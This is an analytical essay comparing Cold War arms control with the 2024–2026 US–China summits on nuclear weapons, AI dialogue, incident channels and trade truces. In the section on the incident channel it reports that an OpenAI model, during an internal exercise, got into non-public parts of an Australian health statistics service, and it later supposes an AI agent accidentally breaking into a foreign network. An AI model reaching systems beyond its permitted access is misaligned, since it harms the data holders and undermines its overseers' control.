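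*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) treats the treaties as part of the political settlement, so it makes little sense to ask which came first. Soviet leaders in the early 1960s feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and use them to press for new borders. The test ban made it much harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them. It also came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and Moscow would leave West Berlin alone. The treaty eased tension because it indirectly addressed the dispute most likely to cause a war. A US–China equivalent would have to come with some understanding about Taiwan, which would be much harder to reach than a limit on AI models.

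A fourth view is that arms control and détente were mostly separate, and Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, argues that people have overestimated the causal link between them. In his account, détente came from American exhaustion in Vietnam and a Soviet wish for recognition as a superpower, and it ended when both trends reversed. Arms control came from the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which convinced both governments that trying to upset the military balance could destroy them. Arms control had narrower aims, so it lasted longer. After détente collapsed, Washington and Moscow both said they would respect SALT II, and the United States dropped that commitment only in 1986.

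Sokov's account fits the dates best, although arms control started without détente in 1963 and survived without it after 1979. In 1972 and 1987, when the rivals accepted limits on missiles they were building or deploying, relations were already improving. This history gives Ferguson good reason to think that rivals can agree on limits, but much less reason to think that limits will end a wider rivalry. After SALT I, the competition moved to the developing world, where Soviet leaders regarded détente as another form of class struggle.

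### Do deals need parity?

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, from September 2026, he argues that a country ahead in a vital technology won't give up its lead, and that a country behind won't accept a limit that keeps it behind. He says every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms came either when the two sides were at overall parity or after one had decided it could not win. He concludes that Washington should first persuade Beijing that China cannot catch up in AI.

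SALT II, the START treaty of 1991 and New START in 2010 fit easily because they set equal ceilings. SALT I is harder to fit because its limits were unequal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement held the United States to 1,054 silos for land-based missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618. By scrapping older launchers, the United States could go from 656 submarine launch tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. Before any such additions, the Soviet Union had 2,358 silos and tubes to America's 1,710, or 38% more.

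McGuire replies that SALT I did not limit warheads, in which the Americans were ahead. They had begun to fit missiles with MIRVs, separate warheads that can each hit a different target, and the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 of them when the freeze ended in 1977. The agreement also left out bombers and the American nuclear forces based closer to Soviet territory. So parity in 1972 meant that the Soviet lead in launchers roughly offset the American lead in warheads. This description is reasonable, but no formula converts launchers into warheads, so the two governments had to decide for themselves that the balance was close enough.

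For Nixon, the alternative to an unequal freeze was a worse inequality later. Russian Life (2007) reports that the Soviets were adding some 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had added none since 1967. Nixon told Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and were still building, and Congress was unwilling to pay for a response. The Soviets also made a concession by leaving MIRVs, which only the Americans had, out of the agreement. Moscow tested its own MIRVed land-based missile in 1973, and a few years after the agreement American officials were worrying about Soviet MIRVs. The Soviets eventually put more warheads on each missile than the Americans did.

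The ABM Treaty is an awkward case for McGuire because the United States accepted a limit on a technology in which it led. He answers that the Soviet Union led in deployment, and that Washington expected Moscow to overwhelm any shield with cheap missiles. The historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), gives a more political explanation. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wanted a dozen missile-defence sites and believed that American electronics would beat anything the Soviets could build. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding even the first phase, which passed only with the vice president's vote. Laird then backed a strict treaty, so that Moscow could build no more than Congress would allow him. When Congress later seemed more willing to fund defences, he asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but the United States settled for equality.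 A leading country may therefore accept limits if it expects politics at home to hold it back anyway.

McGuire bases the other category, the side that has given up on winning, mainly on the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 283 launchers. The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, where Moscow was far ahead, and excluded sea- and air-launched missiles, where Washington was ahead. McGuire attributes these concessions to Gorbachev's belief that his country could no longer afford the arms race. Kieninger adds that NATO had to deploy its own missiles in 1983 before Moscow would bargain seriously. Both points support those who want Washington to build first and negotiate later, but Gorbachev's concessions also secured the removal of American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, from where they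 could have reached Soviet territory within minutes.

In 1987, however, the Soviet Union was losing an economic and technological contest, not a contest in warhead numbers. Its stockpile peaked at about 40,000 warheads, compared with an American peak of about 31,000. McGuire judges SALT I by launchers and warheads but the INF Treaty by economic stamina. If the measure can change from case to case, the rule will fit almost any treaty.

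Even so, two agreements don't fit well. When the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, it was well behind in nuclear weapons but had not stopped competing, as its later build-up showed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that the ban could widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. McGuire argues that both sides gave up little, because they had already run many tests. The other case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Maurer uses to show how a deal can give each side a different advantage. Japan had not concluded that it was beaten, but it accepted six tons of battleships for every ten that the United States had. In return, the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.

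So a weaker country may sign if the limit leaves it free to catch up, or if it gets something it values more. McGuire's rule is stricter, but it is still a good guide to what Beijing will resist. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist describes bringing up US–Soviet nuclear coordination in a conversation in Beijing and being told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

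### Tactical bargaining and the naval treaty

Sceptics object that Moscow negotiated only to gain time. Ferguson himself wrote this after the 2020 US election. In *How Biden and Xi Can Keep the New Cold War from Turning Hot*, he says that the Soviet Union signed SALT I for tactical reasons, while still seeking nuclear superiority and supporting friendly forces across the developing world. He thinks that Nixon's trip to China in February 1972 forced Moscow into détente. The dates don't quite fit, because Washington and Moscow had announced the framework for SALT I in May 1971, two months before Kissinger's first secret visit to Beijing. The opening to China may have helped to close the deal, but it did not start the negotiation. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, now applies the same objection to China, arguing that Beijing would gain by slowing everyone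 else while it tries to speed up.

The objection is largely true, but it applies to Washington as well. In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger sought an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The Pentagon made sure the ABM Treaty permitted research and had a withdrawal clause, so that the United States could build a full shield when politics allowed. Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary, and the United States used it thirty years later. If tactical motives ruled out useful agreements, neither power could have signed one. Motives matter less than whether the limit makes each side give something up while it is in effect, and whether the other side would notice cheating.

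The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made a different historical argument just before the May 2026 summit. In *AI Dialogue with China*, it uses the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and for about a decade this seemed to work. Japan then left the treaty and built warships without regard to its limits. The others had spent years designing their fleets around limits Japan no longer accepted, so the treaty had favoured the country most willing to leave it. The institute fears an AI agreement would do the same and wants Washington to talk to Beijing without signing one.

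This overstates what the treaty did. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave and did so at the end of 1934, so the limits applied until the end of 1936. The notice warned the other navies, which a secret build-up would not have done. The American navy was also smaller than the treaties allowed, because Congress had not paid for all the permitted ships. The treaty did not prevent war in the Pacific, but a naval arms race in the 1920s might not have either.

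The institute makes a stronger case about hidden cheating, citing the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that spies can watch, but outsiders could not tell an AI research programme that complied with an agreement from one that violated it. The comparison is therefore a weak argument against arms control in general, but a much stronger one against signing any AI limit that nobody can check.

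### What the limits achieved

The agreements restrained the arms build-up while they lasted, though less than their admirers say. SALT I froze the number of land-based missiles for five years, which prevented about 1,000 Soviet missiles if the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept adding 200 a year. The number is probably lower, since the build-up would have slowed at some point. Both sides also put more warheads on the missiles they had. In the 1980s the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained that negotiators had argued over numbers and neglected the technology that made a first strike more tempting.

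The ABM Treaty stopped a race in missile defences, which *SALT Treaties* calls costly and useless. Both sides doubted whether the systems were worth the money, which made them easier to give up.

The 1972 agreements also made later ones easier to verify. Each government promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Fifteen years later, the INF Treaty went much further. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles. Some of the American missiles were destroyed at an army ammunition plant in Texas. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles.

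The largest cuts came after the Cold War. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* puts the two arsenals at roughly 4,000 warheads each today, about a tenth of the Soviet peak. Treaties explain only part of the reduction, because the rivalry had ended, and in 1991 both presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

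### Conditions for a US–China agreement

The conditions below were present for most of the agreements that mattered. None of them guarantees a deal.

1. The two sides are at rough parity, or the weaker one has given up on winning or gets something it values more. *Unmet* for nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) observed that Beijing could accept parity but Washington could not, and the United States still has about six times as many warheads in its stockpile. *Disputed* for AI, where China is only months behind and, according to McGuire, still believes it can take the lead.

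2. Both governments fear a shared disaster more than they want to win. *Disputed.* Sokov thinks it would take another shock like Cuba to restart arms control, if the world survived it. War on the Rocks warns that AI may offer less basis for restraint than nuclear weapons did, because the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, whereas some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it.

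3. Each government has a reason at home to stop, such as cost or public opposition. *Disputed.* Ferguson thinks the United States cannot afford an open-ended race. Thornton sees little appetite in Washington for defence cuts, and says that Beijing doesn't regard itself as racing.

4. Each side can check the other without exposing too much of itself. *Met* for missile silos, which satellites can count, and *unmet* for AI. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence (2023)* quotes, explain why this is hard. The openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. China has more to lose here than the Soviet Union did in 1972, because it relies on uncertainty about its forces to deter the United States over Taiwan.

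5. Both sides keep weapons talks apart from their other quarrels. *Unmet.* Carter cut off almost all contact with Moscow after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Shultz had to rebuild it piece by piece. China ended its nuclear talks with Washington over arms for Taiwan.

6. For nuclear limits, the two sides have some understanding on missile defence. *Unmet.* The ABM Treaty supplied one in 1972. In 1987 Gorbachev signed without one, after he had stopped insisting on limits to Reagan's shield. China has no such understanding with the United States about Golden Dome.

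## Judging the summits of 2024 to 2026 against arms control

Few of those conditions hold today. American and Chinese presidents nevertheless met five times between November 2024 and November 2026, and several of the meetings ended with announcements about nuclear weapons or AI. The mood at these meetings is a poor guide to whether arms control has begun. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged at the latest one. Their governments still remained divided over AI chips and export controls.

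### Four questions to ask of a summit

1. *Does the outcome name what is limited?* New START did, with its ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. A promise to keep AI "under human control" does not, until somebody lists the decisions that a human must take.

2. *Does it appoint negotiators and set a date?* A finished treaty has no need of this. A promise to talk is worth little without it, because officials rarely begin a difficult negotiation that nobody has told them to begin.

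3. *Can each side check the other?* Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer or a computer program chose a target.

4. *Is there a consequence for breach?* No court can punish a nuclear power, so the usual consequence is that the other side stops complying too, as the United States did under New START in 2023. The commitment has to be clear enough for both sides to recognise a breach.

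The second question matters most early on. When the SALT talks opened in 1969, the answer to the other three would have been no, because the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet agreed to limit anything. But each had sent a delegation with orders to negotiate, and they reached their first agreements in 1972.

The table applies the questions to the five meetings. Shenzhen has two rows, one for a published declaration with Russia and one for an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI that is known only from Bessent's account.

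| Meeting | Names what is limited? | Negotiators and a date? | Can each side check? | Consequence for breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Partly: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | No |
| Busan, October 2025 | No; the main results concerned trade | No | No | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No | No; Bessent promised an AI safety protocol | No | No |
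| Washington, September 2026 | No | Partly: an AI exchange due by November, with no negotiators named | No | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: declaration with Russia | No | No; a nuclear dialogue with no date | No | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: military AI | Partly: no major military operation without a human involved | No | No | No |

None of the 24 answers is a plain yes, and only three are a partial yes. The two governments also described some outcomes differently. This matters because neither can easily hold the other to a commitment the other has never put in writing.

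### Lima and Busan

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026). China's summary made the same point. This is the most exact wording from any of the five meetings, because it names both the weapon and the decision. However, neither government can see inside the other's command posts to check that humans remain in control.

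Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed mainly on a trade truce. The following month, Bessent spoke of up to four more meetings in 2026 as both sides tried to preserve the truce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). The Chinese readout mentioned AI only in a list of areas of possible cooperation, and the American fact sheet dealt mostly with trade. The main nuclear news that day was a step away from arms control. Shortly before the meeting, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

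### Beijing and "strategic stability"

The May 2026 summit in Beijing produced the slogan "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Beijing uses the phrase broadly, although it sounds like arms control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report on the Shenzhen meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, sets the phrase beside trade, illegal drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, online fraud, the safety risks of AI, and Taiwan, but does not mention either country's nuclear forces.

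*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the same agency, quotes Xi as saying that he and Trump had since given the slogan new content, "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity". Fairness and reciprocity also appear in the title of the White House's fact sheet on the September summit, which includes "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China". In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but the Chinese accounts give no deadline and do not name anyone to write it. Even a finished plan might contain no arms control, since most of the subjects on Xi's list have nothing to do with weapons.

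Trump uses nuclear terms just as loosely. He has talked about "denuclearization" with China and Russia since his first term, but the word can mean anything from small cuts to abolition. His remarks around the Beijing summit raised hopes of nuclear talks, but by December 2026 no negotiation had followed with either country.

The most concrete news on AI from Beijing came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). This is compatible with McGuire's rule that a leading country won't accept limits, because Bessent was describing a conversation, which wouldn't reduce the United States' lead.

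### Washington: the SI Dialogue and the incident channel

The September results grew out of trade diplomacy. Before Xi's visit, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism.

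Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was due by November 2026. The first Chinese readout was more reserved. In the passages Lonergan quotes, China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control".

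Beijing took a few days to confirm the American account that the two sides had agreed to the dialogue and an incident channel. On 24 September, a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to the emergency hotline that Bessent had described, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to both arrangements and that the next round would be in November. In Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges.

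The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House as saying that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's announcement used only "artificial intelligence". Its Chinese report from Shenzhen used "super intelligence" in summarizing Trump's remarks but "artificial intelligence" in Xi's. The choice of term could affect which incidents the channel covers. A channel for "AI incidents" might cover a fault in a simple program that steers military drones, while one for "super intelligence" incidents might cover only the most advanced models.

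EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that as of 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert. An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows why the reporting threshold matters. During an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to guess whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing.

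The September summit did not limit AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the American account, the nuclear discussion concerned other countries' programmes. The two presidents agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon and discussed North Korea, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

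### Shenzhen: the declaration with Russia

On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin for their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen, where all three were attending a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The 80-minute meeting produced a short declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. The first three of the declaration's four numbered points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the powers of the International Criminal Court.

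The fourth point covers nuclear weapons in two sentences. The presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They do not say who will take part, when it will start, or whether it will cover the size of their own arsenals.

The three presidents issued a joint text, so differences between American and Chinese accounts are not a problem here. The White House released it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), while the Chinese title puts China first. The declaration also commits the three countries to "strategic stability", alongside "international security". On the same day, Xi endorsed strategic stability in a statement about war and peace with two other nuclear powers and used the same term in a bilateral meeting to describe a relationship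 that also covers online fraud.

The presidents' remarks around the declaration were more interesting than its text. The Arms Control Association reports that Trump told Fox News that morning that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons" and that he would love it to stop. By his account, the Chinese replied by asking whether the United States would cut its own arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Trump said deep cuts would be hard for him to make, but he also said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons.

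If Trump described the exchange accurately, an American cut of 2,000 warheads is the closest these summits came to producing a negotiating position. It would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 warheads to 1,700, still nearly three times China's 620. Beijing could present this as a modest request, but many people in Washington would call it unilateral disarmament. The figure is secondhand, from a television interview, and isn't reliable enough to treat as a Chinese offer.

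Xi's published statement repeated China's long-standing call for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons. It left out China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will join arms control. The omission may be a sign of flexibility, but it's weak evidence, because the statement was short and China's request, as Trump described it, would amount to the same condition with a specific number added.

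### Shenzhen: Bessent's account of military AI

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports two versions he gave of it. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

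The two versions forbid different things. A drone that picks and attacks a single truck without asking anyone would break a rule about "any military decisions", but probably not one about major operations. "Involved" is also vague. A human would be involved whether an officer studied each target for an hour or approved a program's list of several hundred. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

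China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account. In both of Xinhua's reports on the meeting, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither report mentions military AI. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described, but it closely follows the Chinese readout from September, so it isn't evidence that the presidents agreed to anything new in Shenzhen.

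There are innocent explanations. The presidents may have discussed the subject briefly, and Bessent may have presented a general exchange as a rule. Chinese officials may also have accepted the idea but preferred not to announce a limit on their armed forces. Or Xi may have agreed only to the general principle in the Chinese text. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened. An American planner would be unwise to rely on the commitment until Beijing states it in its own words.

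Both governments published the 2024 Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. The 2026 commitment, if it exists, is much broader, extending to every major military operation, but it rests on one side's account. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also an odd choice to announce a military commitment, and he did so in a television interview that also covered chips and tariffs.

### Did the November exchange take place?

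The SI Dialogue was the only result with anything like a deadline, so it is the easiest test of follow-through. The American side said it would meet "by November", Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his remarks as a new Shenzhen dialogue. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed those topics, and a week after Bessent spoke the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

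It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Xinhua's reports on the Trump–Xi meeting and the Reuters account of Bessent's interview don't mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or later, or they may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. But as of early December, there seems to be no public record of a separate meeting, an agenda or a result.

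A missed date would be tolerable, since governments often postpone meetings. An unannounced meeting is harder to judge. It could be a sign of serious work, because officials sometimes speak more freely in private, but other countries, AI companies and the US and Chinese legislatures would be unable to tell whether the dialogue was active.

### The case against the summits

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the three-way declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he describes the Shenzhen meeting as made for television and says Trump doesn't seem to understand that disarmament takes more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities". He wants the three leaders to have senior diplomats and experts develop balanced proposals for capping and reducing their arsenals,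 then negotiate over them, and to freeze their nuclear forces in the meantime.

Kimball compares the declaration with one from January 2022, in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, affirmed, as the 2026 text does, that a nuclear war cannot be won. In 2022 the five governments also stated a desire to work with all countries towards disarmament, with "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons". The 2026 text contains nothing like this. The five countries have already held a dialogue on nuclear risks, known as the P5 process, since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

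The language is weaker than it was in 2022, but the stronger language had little value. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the month after it signed the 2022 statement, and Washington then broke off its separate talks with Moscow on strategic stability. A sentence about a world without nuclear weapons would not have made the Shenzhen declaration much more useful. The record of the P5 process is a stronger reason for doubt than the weaker wording. That process has met for sixteen years without an agreement, so the presidents ought to explain what a second dialogue will do differently. They could answer that the new one has fewer members and that they ordered it themselves, but they haven't said this.

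Erica Lonergan, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, classes the September measures on AI as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She doesn't dismiss the dialogue and the incident channel, but argues that they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that neither comes with verification or enforcement.

Her classification is right, so a hotline that fails all four questions in the table may still be a good hotline. But it would be a mistake to count it as a first limit on AI, or to offer a concession for it as though it were one.

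### The case for them

A summit can begin a process that produces a treaty years later, so judging it by its immediate results can be too pessimistic. At their Geneva summit in 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev first jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They signed the INF Treaty two years later.

But the same sentence led to a treaty after 1985 and to nothing after 2022, so something else must have made the difference. One likely reason is that American and Soviet negotiators had already resumed talks in 1985, with specific missiles on the agenda, so their leaders could step in to break a deadlock. The presidents who met in Shenzhen had no such talks under way. US and Chinese officials did meet quietly during 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association. Those meetings took place on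 the sidelines of larger gatherings and were about an accusation, but they show that the two governments can discuss a nuclear subject without a summit.

The AI talks offer a little more support. In May Bessent promised a protocol, and by September the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel, which Beijing confirmed in its own words. This progress may have been possible because Bessent and He already had a working relationship on trade, which the nuclear side lacks. Trade officials can probably exchange information on model testing, but a rule on military AI would need the defence ministries to take part.

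Confidence-building measures are also useful in their own right. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese company's network, a quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating, even if relations were terrible. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, officials could mistake a technical accident for an attack even if they had a channel for sending messages.

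A confidence-building measure, like a treaty, can be vague or precise. The 1963 memorandum that created the Washington–Moscow hotline specified the teleprinters at each end and the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The US and Chinese governments have published nothing comparable about the AI channel. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, which overlaps with the testing agenda Bessent described.

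Critics also worry that summits make Washington hold back measures Beijing would dislike, the "China calendar" problem that the Reagan Foundation described. But three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and the meeting still went ahead. One case can't show that American officials never delay such measures, but it shows that Beijing will sometimes tolerate one just before a summit.

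CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts were already describing a "fragile US-China detente" after Shenzhen. If that description is right, tension eased before the two governments had agreed to limit any weapon. This is closer to the sequence before the 1972 and 1987 agreements than to Ferguson's proposal to begin with arms control. It also means that either side could undo the easing without breaking a formal promise.

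Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The most significant result there would be a practical detail, such as the names of the officials who will lead the nuclear dialogue, a date for their first meeting, or a written definition of an AI incident. A Chinese text that repeated Bessent's rule on military operations would also be more significant than another joint declaration on peace.

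## Whether trade truces and economic derisking can stand in for arms control

The most specific promises from these summits were about trade. The two governments specified tariff rates, tonnages and an expiry date, and each could check the other's compliance at its own ports. If promises like these could calm the rivalry, negotiators might not need to attempt the much harder job of limiting weapons. Supporters of derisking hope instead that each country will have less to fear once it depends less on the other for essentials.

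### Derisking since 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularised the term "derisking" when she said in Brussels on 30 March 2023 that Europe should "de-risk" and not "de-couple" (*Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*, 2023). She considered most trade with China harmless, but Europe bought 98% of its rare earths there. These metals go into the magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. Her economic plan was for Europe to make its industry more competitive, use its existing trade laws more boldly, write new ones for sensitive fields such as AI, and coordinate with its partners.

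Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took up the idea four weeks later. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said American policy had assumed that trade would make other countries more peaceful, but trade had not stopped China's military expansion or Russia's invasions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes him as concluding that "we are for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". Sullivan also wanted strict controls on a few military technologies, an approach he called a "small yard" with a "high fence".

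Both speeches presented derisking as protection against shortages and blackmail, not as a way to limit weapons. Beijing's own policy works against derisking. Von der Leyen quoted Xi as saying that China must make foreign supply chains more dependent on it to form "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability".

### The truce and its terms

China used that capability in 2025. It began to require export licences for seven rare earths in April, as both governments raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and announced much wider controls in October. At Busan on 30 October, Trump and Xi suspended many of the latest measures for a year. The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said he had met He Lifeng to see whether they could do "a bigger deal",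 but did not promise one by the new deadline.

The table gives the main terms after the extension, as reported in *China extends US trade truce by two months* (Reuters, 2026) and, for the American suspensions, in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026).

| Measure | Terms until 10 January 2027 | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | China suspends an extra 24% tariff on American goods but keeps another of 10% | Prices |
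| Critical minerals | China waives some of its export controls | Supplies to factories |
| Blacklists | China suspends measures against 27 American companies; Washington suspends a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of listed companies | Who may trade with whom |
| Shipping | China suspends special port fees on US-linked ships; Washington suspends measures against China's maritime industry | Freight costs |

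China had also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in 2026, along with other farm goods. It was on course to meet the soybean pledge by November but had bought only a fraction of the other goods, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Tariffs matter least for security. A carmaker can pay a tariff and pass on the cost, but it can't build an electric motor without magnets. The mineral waivers therefore relieve more of the immediate pressure on the United States than the tariff cuts do, but Beijing keeps its power to apply that pressure. The Busan agreement left in place the licences that China introduced in April 2025, and rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned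 not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once.

The Board of Trade, which the two presidents agreed to set up in May 2026, is meant to outlast the truce. Ng reports that it first met on 13 November, by video. Its tasks include negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side, which some reports give as a combined $60 billion. The sociologist Junmin Wang, in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks that regular negotiations could discourage either government from surprising the other. Military confidence-building measures serve roughly the same purpose. But Shambaugh (2026), in *Parsing the Results of the Xi-Trump Summit*, points out that the board deals only with "non-sensitive goods". Its remit therefore leaves out anything an arms control negotiator would want to discuss.

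### The chip sales

American policy on AI chips has moved back and forth during the same period. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD, two American chip designers, sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Bessent called this a "beta test" that other industries might copy, Fortune (2025) reported. On 8 December Trump offered China more powerful chips for a 25% share, a scheme that FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls "pay-to-play". (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a hawkish think tank in Washington.)

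The main chip on offer was Nvidia's H200. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, none had reportedly reached China by May 2026 because the Communist Party restricted purchases. Lizzi Lee, an economist at the Asia Society, describes a dispute inside China between companies that want the computing power and security officials who fear becoming dependent on it, so the officials were in effect derisking.

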